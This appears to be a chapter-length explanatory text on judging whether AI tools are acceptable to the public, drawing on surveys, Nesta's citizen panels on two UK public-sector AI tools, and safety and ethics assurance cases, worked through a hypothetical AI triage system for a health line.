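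People will also answer questions that they haven't understood. In a pilot study, Lima and colleagues found that participants took "rule of law" to mean a set of legal rules, missing the idea that governments have to obey them too. The researchers rewrote the question in plain words and excluded anyone who later misunderstood "risk" or "AI system". This made the answers more meaningful but the sample less like the public. Some people have no firm view. *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* (Kennedy, 2025) found that Americans' reactions to AI in political speeches, songs and five other cases leaned negative, but many didn't express an opinion either way.

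Wording can even reverse a practical conclusion. Pew's respondents insisted on human review of AI in healthcare. Lima and colleagues' participants rated human oversight the least important of ten legal requirements and accuracy the most important, though the two ratings differed by only half a point on a seven-point scale. A manager who had read only the Pew survey would decide differently about whether to keep nurses on the line than one who had read only Lima and colleagues' study.

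Survey answers are also an uncertain guide to what people will do. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 43% of the members of the public who used AI at work did so without their employer's endorsement, so actual use may be much higher than official policies or cautious survey answers suggest. Eriksson and colleagues found that people more readily accepted uses of AI they had experienced. Experience may have reassured them, or they may have tried only what they already found acceptable, and a survey at a single point in time can't show which. Opinions also vary with time and place. Older Germans saw more risk in AI than younger ones, whereas *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) found that young American adults were the most likely to expect AI to harm them and society.

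### When a majority isn't enough

A large and accurate survey can still mislead the managers if they look only at the total. Suppose 70% of native speakers accept AI sorting on the health line and 30% of other callers do. Because the others make up a tenth of callers, overall acceptance is

0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66%

The managers would have a two-thirds majority for a system that doubles missed emergencies among the group that mostly rejects it. A survey of 1,000 callers would include only about 100 people from that group, so the margin of error for their answers would be about 9 percentage points. A survey in a single language would miss many of them.

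Mun and colleagues found this kind of split. Support for developing AI was about 15 percentage points lower among participants who weren't men, after adjustment for other characteristics. Support for AI in human jobs was about 18 points lower among people who often experienced discrimination. The second figure comes from only 100 participants, so it could be very inaccurate. Still, people who have often been treated unfairly may have good reason to expect the same from a new system.

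Simulating the missing respondents with AI doesn't solve the problem. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that such synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly. The errors are especially large for some groups, including Black adults, where the managers most need help.

### Whether opinion is evidence about risk

Suppose most people call the health line's system dangerous, but it has passed its tests. One view is that their answers are evidence only about values. People can say how bad missed emergencies are, or whether it is fair for one group to bear more of them, but they can't know the miss rate. Lima and colleagues' results support this view, since people who see roughly equal risk in summarizing a book and in predicting crime from someone's personality aren't judging risk very well. In Brauner and colleagues' study, the public also tended to see less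 benefit where they saw more risk, and this link was about twice as strong as among experts. Something can be both risky and beneficial, as surgery is, so such a strong link suggests that a general liking or dislike of AI affects both ratings.

The opposing view is that ordinary people know things about risk that experts don't. They know how they describe pain when they are frightened, whether they would hang up on a machine, and how officials have treated them before. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) provides some support. Its 960 American participants considered 24 scenarios in which generative AI might fail and identified a wide range of risks once they had a concrete situation to think about. They were less aware of harm from how companies develop the systems.

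The two views conflict less if we separate what could go wrong from how often it does. Public answers are weak evidence about frequency, so the managers shouldn't raise their estimate of the miss rate because callers are worried. But if several callers say they would play down their symptoms to a machine, they have identified a possible failure that the managers can test for with recorded or acted calls. Public opinion also matters as evidence of what people value. Researchers have known since Fischhoff's surveys that people care about choice and control as well as deaths, and no test of the software can establish how much these should count.

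### A survey for the health line

The managers could design a usable survey along these lines:

1. Describe the actual system in plain words: who runs it, what it replaces, how many emergencies it and the nurses miss in each language group, and how a caller can reach a human. Give half the respondents, chosen at random, a version in which a nurse reviews the system's decisions. The difference between the halves shows how much that safeguard matters to people.
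2. Draw random samples of about 400 native speakers and 400 other callers from the call records, and interview them in their own languages. This gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points for each group. Add a random sample of residents who have never called.
3. Ask how acceptable the system is, with "don't know" as an option, and then ask about benefit, risk, honesty, unnaturalness and accountability. Ask separately whether respondents would use the line themselves and whether they would want it for their neighbours.
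4. Ask for reasons and for what would change the respondent's mind, then have people read the answers.
5. Include a few questions to check understanding. Report the results with and without those who fail, because they will be calling the line too.
6. Publish the results for each group, and decide beforehand what level of refusal in any group would lead to a redesign.

During the trial, the managers could also let some callers choose between the system and a nurse, then compare their choices with the survey results. If 60% call the system acceptable but 80% pick the nurse when waiting times are equal, many of the 60% probably accept the system only if they can choose a nurse instead.

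## Asking a group of citizens to judge one tool

Someone who answers the health line's survey would read a short description of the system and give a verdict a minute later. They couldn't ask how it works or hear from anyone who disagrees with them. Deliberative polling is meant to fix this by polling people before and after they learn about a question and discuss it. Its samples are much smaller, because several hours of briefing and discussion per person are expensive.

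Nesta, a British research foundation, used the method in 2025 to have members of the public judge two AI tools for public services. One writes up social workers' meetings. A few months later, a separate study reported social workers' experiences with tools of this kind, so we can compare those experiences with the public's fears.

### How Nesta's process works

Nesta's *The AI Social Readiness process* describes the main steps. An independent AI expert first assesses the tool against a standard list of risks: inaccuracy, unfair outcomes, loss of privacy, results that nobody can explain, declining performance, deliberate manipulation and environmental cost. The expert works from information from the developer, such as pilot results. Nesta then writes scripts for short videos about the tool, and Nesta staff, an AI expert and the developer check them for accuracy and balance.

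Groups of about eight people meet for three and a half hours, either online or in person, with a facilitator. According to Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025), they receive £70 for an online session and £90 for one in person. They first answer questions about their attitudes and watch videos about AI in general, which are the same for every tool. Then they learn how the public service works now, what the tool would do, its benefits and risks, and what the developer has done about the risks. Between videos they hold nine discussions of 5 to 12 minutes each, or between 45 minutes and an hour and three quarters in total.

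Towards the end, everyone votes on five questions that never change:

- How do you feel about the use of this tool in public services?
- Do you value its benefits?
- Are you comfortable with its level of risk?
- Do the benefits outweigh the risks?
- Will it benefit the service?

Nesta publishes a label showing the votes and the main points from the discussions. A longer report contains advice for the developer and for organisations that want to use the tool, along with the developer's response.

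A label applies only to the tool in its current form. Nesta requires a new assessment if people no longer have to approve the AI's output, if the tool starts making recommendations or decisions, or if a technical change makes it less accurate, more biased or less secure. The last condition is hard to apply, because someone would have to measure accuracy before and after each change, and Nesta leaves the re-evaluation to the developer.

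Nesta asks the five questions only once, after the discussions, so the votes show what people thought of a tool after three hours but not how many had changed their minds about it. It does poll people both before and after on how much they know about AI in public services and how far they trust the public sector to use it responsibly.

### The two pilots

The first tool, Consult, comes from the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a team inside the British government. It finds themes in the public's replies to government consultations, and officials choose which themes to use. In May and June 2025, 144 people assessed it.

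The second, Magic Notes, comes from the company Beam. It records a social worker's meeting, transcribes it and drafts a summary, which the social worker has to check before it goes into the case file. In September and October, 101 members of the public and 36 people who receive social care assessed it. The results are in Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?*, and those for Consult are in Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?*

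| Vote after discussion | Consult: yes / no | Magic Notes (general public): yes / no |
|---|---|---|
| Positive about its use | 60% / 18% | 83% / 10% |
| Value the benefits | 71% / 9% | 87% / 6% |
| Comfortable with the level of risk | 42% / 34% | 72% / 15% |
| Benefits outweigh risks | 45% / 29% | 74% / 11% |
| Will benefit the service | 67% / 10% | 86% / 5% |

Of the people who receive care, 75% were positive about Magic Notes.

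Nesta's summary of the Consult results says that most people were comfortable with this use of AI, which is hard to reconcile with the 42% who were comfortable with its level of risk. Nesta also concluded that the ratings for both tools "suggest overall public satisfaction" with them in their current form. It had no published pass mark, so the tools got the same verdict even though 45% of people thought the benefits of one outweighed its risks and 74% thought so of the other.

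The discussions explain some of the doubts about Consult. More than three quarters of participants were still concerned about manipulation after hearing what i.AI planned to do about it, and some complained that nobody had quantified the risks. Many groups also disliked the use of a model from OpenAI, an American company. This fits Scheer and Sonnberger's argument that people respond to the actors behind a technology. i.AI replied that it could change models and was already testing others.

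Magic Notes had an advantage because people badly wanted social care to improve. Only 13% were satisfied with how it works now, and over 90% thought it important to free up social workers' time. But its panel was also more trusting at the start, when 46% of members trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, compared with 34% of the Consult panel. By the end of its sessions, the Consult panel had reached only 45%. Some of the gap between the two tools could therefore come from differences between the panels' members.

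### The demand for human oversight

After discussing six safeguards, participants in both panels picked up to three that mattered most to them. Human oversight was the most common choice, picked by 85% of the Consult panel and 89% of the Magic Notes panel. If participants had picked at random, we would expect at most 50% to choose it. Nesta describes these people as thinking that oversight is "necessary", which goes a little further than what they were asked, because somebody can put oversight among their top three and still accept a tool without it.

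In CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Jed Meers, a law lecturer at the University of York, presented stronger evidence from an experiment with English carers. Each carer read one of three accounts of a care assessment, chosen at random. In the first, the social worker took notes by hand. In the second, an AI tool took the notes and the social worker checked the summary. The third was the same as the second but didn't mention a check, and it scored far worse on almost every measure. The version with a check did better than handwritten notes on transparency and on whether the person could give enough information for a fair decision, but worse on privacy and on treating the person as more than a case.

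This looks inconsistent with Lima and colleagues' survey, where oversight ranked below accuracy. People may want oversight mainly because they want accurate records, and so rank accuracy higher when both are on the list. They may also assume that somebody checks the records until they read a description that doesn't mention it.

The panel discussions add detail that a vote can't. People on the Magic Notes panel doubted that overworked social workers would keep checking the tool's output. Their fear is reasonable, given how many wrong suggestions the radiologists followed in the mammography experiment. They asked for spot checks, reviews by managers and repeated training, and some wanted an outside regulator involved.

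### What social workers reported

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that studies the effects of AI on society, published *Scribe and Prejudice* in February 2026. CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company concerned with people's rights to social care, summarises the findings. The researchers interviewed 39 people, mostly social workers who had used AI transcription tools, across 17 councils in England and Scotland.

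Most were enthusiastic. Some had halved the time they spent on documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes one who no longer worked at weekends and another who couldn't imagine doing the job without AI. Several felt more present in meetings because they weren't typing, and the tools helped some neurodivergent and disabled staff a great deal.

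They had also seen serious errors. One social worker found a mention of suicidal thoughts in an AI summary, although the client had never mentioned any, and removed the passage before filing the record. An interviewee described a child's file that still contained wrong names, or somebody talking about their cat, because a colleague hadn't proofread the notes properly. Several had seen errors in other people's records, but nobody said they had missed one in their own, which suggests that people overestimate how well they check their own work.

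Social workers spent from a couple of minutes to an hour or more on checking, and some checked so carefully that they saved no time. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the panel's approval, because the panel wanted both the time savings and the careful checking. Parker (2026), an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, argues in *Scribe and prejudice?* that councils should protect the saved time so that social workers can use it for reviewing.

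Councils may have other plans for the time the tool saves. A manager on Nesta's panel said their first thought was to give staff five extra cases, and one manager in the Ada Lovelace study wanted to test whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one. By contrast, the head of social work in Dumfries and Galloway said in CELCIS's webinar that the council had not introduced Magic Notes to save money, because staff were already too busy. So the same tool, with the same label, could lead to careful records in one council and hasty ones in another.

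### What the panel foresaw and what it couldn't know

The panel had predicted the main problems. Inaccuracy was its biggest worry about Magic Notes, with 47% concerned or very concerned. Members expected the software to make mistakes with strong accents and speakers of English as a second language, and expected some social workers to stop checking its output. Both problems came up in the interviews. Panel members also doubted that recording was suitable for abuse victims or for people who couldn't properly consent. Social workers reported that some children disliked being recorded because it reminded them of police interviews.

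Neither the panel nor the interviews can establish how often the tools fail. People in interviews tend to remember striking errors and forget dull ones. Councils had mostly measured hours saved, and the Ada Lovelace study gives no error rate. The study covered several tools, including Magic Notes and Microsoft Copilot, so the false report of suicidal thoughts may not have come from Magic Notes. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* describes an evaluation of Magic Notes that Beam commissioned. Practitioners reported saving time, but also inaccuracies and unfounded assumptions that sometimes took a long time to correct.

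The 72% who were comfortable with the level of risk therefore had no reliable figure for it. Suppose a council files 50,000 AI summaries a year and its social workers catch nine out of ten serious inventions. If one draft in 100 contained such an invention, 50 would end up in people's files every year. If the rate were one in 10,000, there would be one every two years. I expect many people would accept the second rate and reject the first, but they can't make that distinction if they vote without knowing the rate.

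There is no error rate for handwritten notes either. Care users on the panel complained that social workers' notes left a lot out, and Parker accepts that AI records might be as good as an overstretched social worker's, or better. Independent readers could test this without much difficulty by comparing recordings of a few hundred meetings with both kinds of notes and counting the serious mistakes and omissions in each.

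Councils typically delete the recordings after 30 to 60 days. Some panel members were glad of the privacy, but several groups wanted to keep the audio as evidence. Magic Notes links each part of a summary to the recording so that a social worker can check it. Once the recording is deleted, the link can't help if a court questions the summary a year later.

### How much weight the votes can bear

The **sample size** was large enough for the overall result to show that most people like those on the panel supported Magic Notes. Of the 100 people who voted, 83% felt positive about the tool, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 89%. People in the same group influence one another, so the votes weren't fully independent, but even if they carried only as much information as 60 independent votes, the interval would be about 72% to 90%.

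The result for care users is much less certain. With only 36 people, the 75% estimate has a range of about 59% to 86%. Nesta found no statistically significant difference between care users and the general public, but with so few care users, a real difference of 15 points could easily go undetected. The two groups did differ in the discussions, where care users were more likely to ask why nobody had involved people like them in testing and wanted to review the summaries themselves.

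The panel may not represent the country well. In the general public sample, 22% came from the North East of England, which has about 4% of the UK's population, and nobody was recorded as living in Wales or Northern Ireland. Nesta also commissioned a national poll of 2,050 adults, in which 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, 6 points fewer than on the Magic Notes panel at the start. Nesta reports that 41% of those polled thought that AI was dangerous and that the public sector shouldn't use it. There is little other evidence, though. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) calls public views of these tools "heavily underexplored".

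The briefing worries me more than the sample. To brief participants on Magic Notes, Nesta relied mainly on surveys and interviews from Beam's pilots with councils, and on tests by Beam's own engineers. Participants heard that 93% of social workers in the pilots valued the tool and wanted to keep it, which strongly influenced them. But the social workers were the ones who gained the time, and the figure doesn't cover the families in the notes.

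It makes sense to let a developer check the scripts, because it knows the product and can catch factual mistakes. Consult's developer also checked the briefing on it, and people still came away with serious doubts. But Nesta doesn't mention giving a critic or a care users' organisation the same chance to comment. According to Nesta's project page, its advisory group for the project included staff from both Beam and i.AI. Even if Nesta acted in good faith, its briefings could leave out anything its informants never looked for.

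Timing limited what the panel could change. More than 100 councils were already piloting Magic Notes when the panel met, and several groups said that the discussion should have come first. But a panel that meets before any pilot has less evidence. Even this panel couldn't consider the Ada Lovelace study, which came out four months after the sessions. It would help for a panel to meet twice, before the pilot to set conditions and afterwards to decide whether the tool has met them.

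**Nobody has to follow** the group's recommendations. Both developers accepted all of them, which is encouraging, although Beam said it was already working on many. The harder conditions were for councils, such as regular spot checks by managers and clear rules for when someone refuses to be recorded. Beam encourages spot checks but can't make a council carry them out. In the Ada Lovelace study, some councils had banned AI transcription for statutory work, such as formal assessments, while others allowed or encouraged it. Often the individual social worker had to decide.

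### Whether the process finds consent or produces it

Trust that the public sector will use AI responsibly rose from 34% to 45% during the Consult sessions and from 46% to 58% during the Magic Notes sessions. Nesta presents these increases as a success. Kathy Peach, who directs the centre that runs the process, said the process offers a way to build public confidence, "helping people to overcome initial concerns they may have about a tool".

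That is a strange aim for an assessment. If the concerns are justified, people shouldn't overcome them, and an organiser who counts higher trust as a good result has a reason to prefer briefings that raise it. But people often distrust things they know little about, and learning that a tool only drafts notes, and that a social worker checks them, is a good reason to worry less. An increase in trust could therefore come from a favourable briefing or from a better understanding of the tool. Nesta had no comparison group. It also measured trust at the end of a session that participants had enjoyed (they gave it about 9 out of 10), so we don't know whether the increase lasted.

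Nesta also found that people were less concerned about each tool than about AI in general. Beam took this as a sign that its safeguards were working, but people can give these ratings without knowing about the safeguards. For example, a person can be worried about AI in general because of weapons or job losses, but not about a program that takes notes.

In the two pilots, the share of people comfortable with the level of risk was 30 points lower for Consult than for Magic Notes, but trust in the public sector rose almost equally in both. The votes seem to depend at least partly on the tool, while the increase in trust seems to come from taking part. I would therefore take the votes fairly seriously and largely ignore the increase in trust. A better test would be to run the process on a tool known to be bad. If people still came out more trusting and mostly in favour, the process itself would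 be producing their consent.

### A dialogue that started earlier

The University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam, began a public dialogue in November 2025 before choosing which local government projects to support. Its report, *Public dialogue on AI in local government*, covers the first phase, in which 95 Cambridgeshire residents spent five days on an online platform. They watched videos, kept a diary of their dealings with the council and considered five fictional cases, including one about Magic Notes. Afterwards, 29 of them met for a workshop.

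Their view of Magic Notes was close to that of Nesta's panel. They liked the reduction in paperwork, called careful human checking non-negotiable, and wanted councils to set aside time for it. Because they looked at several uses of AI, they could also say where its limits should be. Most were happy for AI to grade potholes and send out a repair team, but many thought it should never make a final decision that directly affects someone's life. They disagreed about using AI to predict which families will need support.

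The residents could influence which tools were built, whereas Nesta's panels could only comment on existing tools. According to ai@cam's *Building AI for public services like public infrastructure* (2026), the residents helped set the selection criteria for the programme, which has since launched six projects with local government partners.

The Cambridge results are hard to check because the interim report describes what "many" or "some" participants felt but gives no votes. A reader can't tell whether a concern came from 60 people or six. The organiser also had an interest in the answer. ai@cam's *The next phase of the AI conversation* (2026) reports that people no longer ask whether local government should use AI, only where it is the right tool. But the dialogue was meant to guide AI projects, and its main questions were about hopes, concerns and conditions. Participants therefore had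 little occasion to discuss whether councils should use AI at all, whereas Nesta at least let people vote against a tool.

### A panel for the health line

Residents in the Cambridge dialogue were much less keen on AI that answers the phone than on AI that takes notes. They pointed out that people often ring the council because everything else has failed, and that elderly or vulnerable callers may need a human voice. This is a warning for the health line's managers, because the same could be true of someone who rings for medical advice at night.

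If the managers copied Nesta's format of 18 groups of eight people and recruited callers in proportion to each language group's share of calls, only about 14 of the 144 would be non-native speakers, often alone at a table where everyone else is fluent. It would be better to hold six of the 18 groups in those callers' own languages and report their votes separately. The briefing should include the miss rates for both language groups, so that people know the risk they are voting on. A patients' organisation and a nurse who opposes the system should review the scripts alongside the supplier.

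The managers could also test how much the briefing affects the votes. Half the groups would see a version that the supplier considers fair, and the other half would see one that the critics consider fair. With 72 people in each half, only a difference of about 23 points or more would be likely to show up clearly, but a difference that large would mean the votes depended heavily on who wrote the briefing. All participants should answer the questions about the system both before and after the briefing.

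Before the first session, the managers should publish the result that would make them change or drop the plan, and promise a written answer to every condition the panel sets. They should hold the sessions before signing a contract and bring the same people back after the trial. If the six groups of non-native speakers rejected the system for their own calls but the other groups accepted it for theirs, the managers could still use it to sort native speakers' calls and leave the rest to nurses.

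## Combining the evidence and deciding

Suppose the health line's AI system was tested on 630 emergencies and missed 13 of the 567 from native speakers and 6 of the 63 from other callers. In the survey, 70% of native speakers and 30% of other callers found the system acceptable, and the citizens' panel was divided in the same way. The managers must now make one decision from miss rates, approval percentages and a list of conditions, which have no common unit.

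### Checklists of qualities

One well-known way to start is a checklist from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from a framework that NIST is now revising, gives seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- it does its intended job accurately and consistently
- it doesn't endanger people, property or the environment
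- it can withstand attacks and recover from failures
- somebody answers for it, and people can get information about it
- people can find out how it works and what its results mean
- it protects privacy
- it is fair, and the people in charge keep harmful bias under control

The seven characteristics don't include public acceptance. It is covered only by the advice that a broad set of interested parties should inform the decision to deploy, so users could still refuse a system that has all seven.

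NIST says developers have to balance the characteristics of trustworthiness according to the use, which suggests that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. But it also says trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which suggests that it can't. The two statements are consistent if balancing starts only once every characteristic has reached some minimum, but NIST leaves the minimum to human judgement. It also concedes that analysis can show how large a trade-off is without showing how to resolve it. For example, removing personal details from recorded calls protects privacy but could make the few recordings from a small language group less useful for testing. The managers can't use the checklist to work out how many missed emergencies to accept for that privacy.

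A checklist is still useful for noticing what everyone forgot. The Alan Turing Institute's *The SAFE-D Principles* recommends using its five principles as a "reflect-list", from which a team may drop any item if it can justify doing so. This avoids pointless paperwork, but a team in a hurry may dismiss items as irrelevant because they are inconvenient.

### Scorecards and averages

Scorecards rate risks with numbers. With the UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), a team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, multiplies the two scores, and compares the result with the level of risk the organisation has agreed to accept. The method is quick and makes people write their risks down. But a very unlikely catastrophe scores 5 (1 × 5), the same as a trivial nuisance that is almost certain (5 × 1). The lowest likelihood score covers everything below 5%, so a one-in-25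 chance gets the same score as a one-in-a-million chance.

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, propose a scorecard for American military systems with five parts:

- alignment: the system does what commanders intend, within their rules
- justified confidence: tests give good reason to rely on it
- governance: somebody oversees it and can stop it
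- data readiness: its training and test data match the conditions of use
- human readiness: operators know how to work with it and when to doubt it

They require each part to meet its own minimum standard. A low score on alignment or confidence should stop deployment until someone fixes the problem. In other cases, commanders could ban the system from certain conditions, or record the weakness and use the system in an emergency. Separate scores are more informative than a total, but "human readiness" covers only operators, commanders and support staff. For the health line, it would include the nurses' training but not the callers' objections.

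Occhipinti, Carnevale and colleagues (2022) address the social side in *SAT*, a method that groups the factors in a technology's social acceptance under user experience, social disruption, effects on values, and trust. They had not validated the method when they published it. They also wanted it to help designers increase adoption, and an organisation that uses it both to assess acceptance and to increase adoption may start to treat every objection as a design problem.

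With a technical score and a social score, it is tempting to take the average. Consider two tools:

| | Reliability | Acceptability | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Tool B | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The tools have equal averages but different problems. Tool A works well, but people have strong reasons to object to it, so it may need a narrower use or a way to opt out. Tool B needs better engineering, and no hospital should use it for emergencies, regardless of how people feel about it.

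Weighting the scores makes matters worse. If reliability has weight w, tool A scores

0.95 × w + 0.30 × (1 − w)

which is 0.56 when w is 0.4 and 0.69 when w is 0.6. With a pass mark of 0.6, whoever picks the weight decides whether the tool passes. The formula also assumes that more reliability can always compensate for less acceptability. On the health line, that would let better results for native speakers cancel out the objections of the callers who bear the extra risk.

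Separate pass marks prevent this. The managers could require 0.95 for reliability and 0.60 for acceptability, and both tools would fail. But a score of 0.59 fails and 0.60 passes, although few surveys are precise enough to tell them apart. Pass marks also can't help anyone choose between two systems that pass, or show how to fix one that fails.

### An argument instead of a score

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true for a stated use. The author breaks the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on something a reader can check. When the main claim is about safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, and other industries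 followed after accidents of their own.

*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends the method from safety to ethics, using an imaginary robo-taxi service as an example. The argument's main claim, supported by five others, is that using the system is ethically acceptable, meaning that the people affected "could not reasonably reject" the decision to deploy it.

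To support the claim about benefit, the operator must identify who gains, how likely the gain is and how much it matters to them. Robo-taxi passengers, for example, might get around more easily, and the operator makes money. Because a hoped-for benefit can't justify a real risk, the operator needs evidence that these gains will occur.

For harm, the operator does the same for every group at risk. Injuries count, but so do anxiety, lost privacy, discrimination and lost jobs.

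Autonomy covers the people closest to the system. The system must not unduly nudge or deceive them, and they should be able to give informed consent and to stop it if it goes wrong. It should also respond to what they consider relevant. For instance, a lone passenger at night might not want the taxi to pick up a group of drunk strangers, even if that would be efficient.

The fairness claim then requires comparing how benefits, risks and limits on autonomy fall on each group. Nobody should bear only risk, or get a minimal benefit without compensation. If taxi drivers lose their jobs and receive nothing, the operator has to change the plan or abandon it. The operator also has to check that the service doesn't deepen existing inequalities. Finally, representatives of the groups negotiate adjustments through reflective equilibrium, the method Taebi uses. Porter and colleagues want an independent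 person, such as an ethicist, to take part so that the richest participants don't dominate.

Transparency supports the other four. The operator must provide enough information, and it must be true, relevant and understandable.

The word "reasonably" means that neither majority support nor a single objector is enough to settle the main claim. A caller whose risk doubles has a stronger objection than one who simply dislikes computers. Votes like those on Nesta's label are still useful evidence of what each group objects to. *E-LENS* (2025) proposes linking users' ethical requirements to claims in the case, which makes it harder to drop a requirement unnoticed. But somebody must judge which objections are reasonable, and an organisation that wants to launch will be tempted to dismiss most of them as unreasonable.

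### A trial on a telephone assistant

*Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) applied the pattern to Dora, an AI system that phones patients of Britain's National Health Service, for example after cataract surgery, and identifies those who need a clinician. In one study, Dora had a sensitivity of 94% compared with an eye doctor who didn't know its recommendations, so it missed about 6% of the patients the doctor would have flagged. In another, 170 patients with an average age of 76 were asked if they would recommend Dora, and their median score was 9 out of 10. Dora would probably have passed a scorecard assessment on both measures.

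Participants in four workshops raised problems that these figures don't cover. Patients whose first language isn't English, or who are uncomfortable on the phone, might get worse care. The participants suggested letting such patients choose a call from a person or giving them a number to ring. Clinicians had little say in whether their hospital used Dora. They could be left with only the difficult cases and be blamed for mistakes they had little power to prevent. But the average wait for follow-up in one cataract service fell from six weeks towards a target of three to four, so even patients who couldn't use Dora might benefit from the time it saved.

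These were interim results, and Kaas and colleagues had not yet involved patient representatives or a wider group of clinicians. They also couldn't settle when a limit on autonomy becomes "undue". They treated accepting the call and staying on the line as consent. The Alan Turing Institute describes a stricter standard for consent to the use of personal data, under which silence isn't consent, and consent isn't free if a person can't refuse or withdraw. By that standard, patients are free to hang up on Dora only if a human then calls them instead.

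### Pass marks first, then an argued trade-off

*Safe, Ethical and Sustainable* (McDermid, Burton and Porter, 2023) adds environmental effects to the argument and combines it with pass marks. Its example is a hypothetical city choosing among three fleets of self-driving electric vehicles to replace 50 diesel buses: 500 small cars, 250 small cars plus 25 buses, or 175 shared shuttles.

Each fleet first has to meet minimum standards. The mixed fleet emits about 87 grams of carbon dioxide per passenger-kilometre, so it fails if the limit is 50 grams and passes if the limit is 100. The shuttles could fail on autonomy, because someone travelling alone late at night can't choose who else gets in. The choice of pass mark can therefore decide the outcome, just as the choice of weights can, which is a good reason to fix it before comparing the options.

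In their example, McDermid and colleagues assume that all three fleets pass. The shuttles are the safest and do well on most other measures, but bus drivers lose their jobs, and disabled people and lone travellers lose some freedom. The planners look for changes that would reduce these losses, rather than deciding how many drivers' jobs a safer fleet is worth. They could retrain the drivers, let disabled people drive into the centre, and add some small cars for those who want to travel alone. These changes create a fourth option, which the planners would not have found by comparing scores for the first three.

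In later work, Habli and colleagues connect the ethics argument to the engineering in a "balanced, integrated and grounded" argument. The ethics argument sits above one about the safety of the whole system, including its human operators, which is in turn supported by arguments about the AI model. A change at one level can undermine the argument at another. For example, if the health line's supplier updates the model, its miss rates may change, which could undermine the argument that the system treats callers fairly. General-purpose models make this harder. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) warn in *What's Your Context* that developing these models can be too complex for established methods, which were designed for a specific context.

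### What to do when the evidence conflicts

If a system is within its risk limit but many people object to it, or exceeds the limit but few people object, the organisation has options besides deploying or rejecting it.

| Option | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No redesign removes a serious harm or a reasonable objection | Everyone loses the benefits |
| Delay | Someone can collect the missing evidence | The present service goes on making its own mistakes |
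| Narrow the use | The evidence is good for some people or tasks only | The rest gain nothing, and some cases end up on the wrong side |
| Add consent or an opt-out | People want different things and a real alternative exists | Some will choose the riskier service |
| Add human checks | The checkers can catch the system's errors | Checks take time and can give false reassurance |
| Release in stages | Tests may have missed something important | The first users bear more of the uncertainty |
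| Explain better | People object because of a factual mistake | Explaining can turn into persuading |

The UK Government's toolkit also includes transferring a risk to a third party. This can protect an organisation's budget, but the line will still miss the same emergencies even if the supplier agrees to pay damages.

Although an opt-out can sometimes answer an objection, popularity can't make up for a failed safety test, because people who like a system may not know how often it fails. An adult may knowingly accept a higher risk for some benefit, but a caller with chest pain can't reasonably study miss rates before choosing.

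If the best plan for the health line would prevent 50 missed emergencies a year, delaying it by six months would mean about 25 more missed emergencies, so the managers need to know what they expect to learn from the delay. A staged release that starts with a tenth of native speakers' calls would include only about 45 emergencies in three months, and at the tested miss rate the system would miss one of them. Forty-five emergencies are enough to reveal a disastrous true miss rate, such as 20%, but not to distinguish 2% from 5%.

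An opt-out would also lead to more missed emergencies. Suppose 30% of native speakers ask for a nurse. The nurses would miss 27 of the 540 emergencies in that group, and the AI system would miss 28 of the remaining 1,260. That makes 55 missed emergencies a year, compared with 40 if everyone used the system. The people who opt out would bear the extra risk themselves, although some people will still think that 15 more missed emergencies are too many to accept for the sake of choice. The managers also can't use general support for such services to predict how many people will opt out, since Mathur and colleagues found that people were more willing to see them exist for others than to use them themselves.

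### When explaining becomes manufacturing consent

Explaining the plan is the easiest option, so organisations tend to try it first. If callers object because they think the line will have no nurses left, telling them that some will remain gives them a good reason to reconsider. But an explanation doesn't resolve the objection of someone who already understands the plan and finds it unfair.

A leaflet could truthfully state, "The new system misses 40% fewer emergencies," because letting the AI system sort every call would cut misses from 100 to 60. But if the leaflet left out that misses would double among callers who aren't native speakers, it would mislead anyone in that group who agreed to the plan after reading it. It would therefore fail Porter and colleagues' standard, which requires information to be relevant and sufficient as well as true.

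An organisation manufactures consent when it chooses information for its effect on approval, or asks for agreement when a refusal would change nothing. The managers can check for the first problem by measuring understanding separately from approval. If a leaflet raises approval from 50% to 70% but only one reader in ten knows the miss rate for their own group, it has persuaded people without informing them. If more readers know the rate and approval falls, the leaflet has informed people, and the managers should keep using it.

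The managers can still argue for the system if they believe it will save lives, as doctors argue for vaccination. But they should make clear that they are advocates, and they shouldn't present the approval they have won as independent evidence that the system is acceptable.

### The health line's decision

The managers can now compare three plans:

| Plan | Native speakers' emergencies missed | Other callers' emergencies missed | Total |
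|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses sort every call | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| AI sorts every call | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| AI sorts native speakers' calls, nurses the rest | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The divided plan misses the fewest emergencies and leaves no group worse off. With this plan, the managers also no longer have to rely on the test's inconclusive result for callers who aren't native speakers.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists both claims that hold only under stated constraints and arguments that rest on a comparison. The health line's case uses both. Its main claim would be: "The AI system may sort calls from native speakers who haven't asked for a nurse, under the conditions in which we tested it, and nobody affected could reasonably reject this." The following claims support it.

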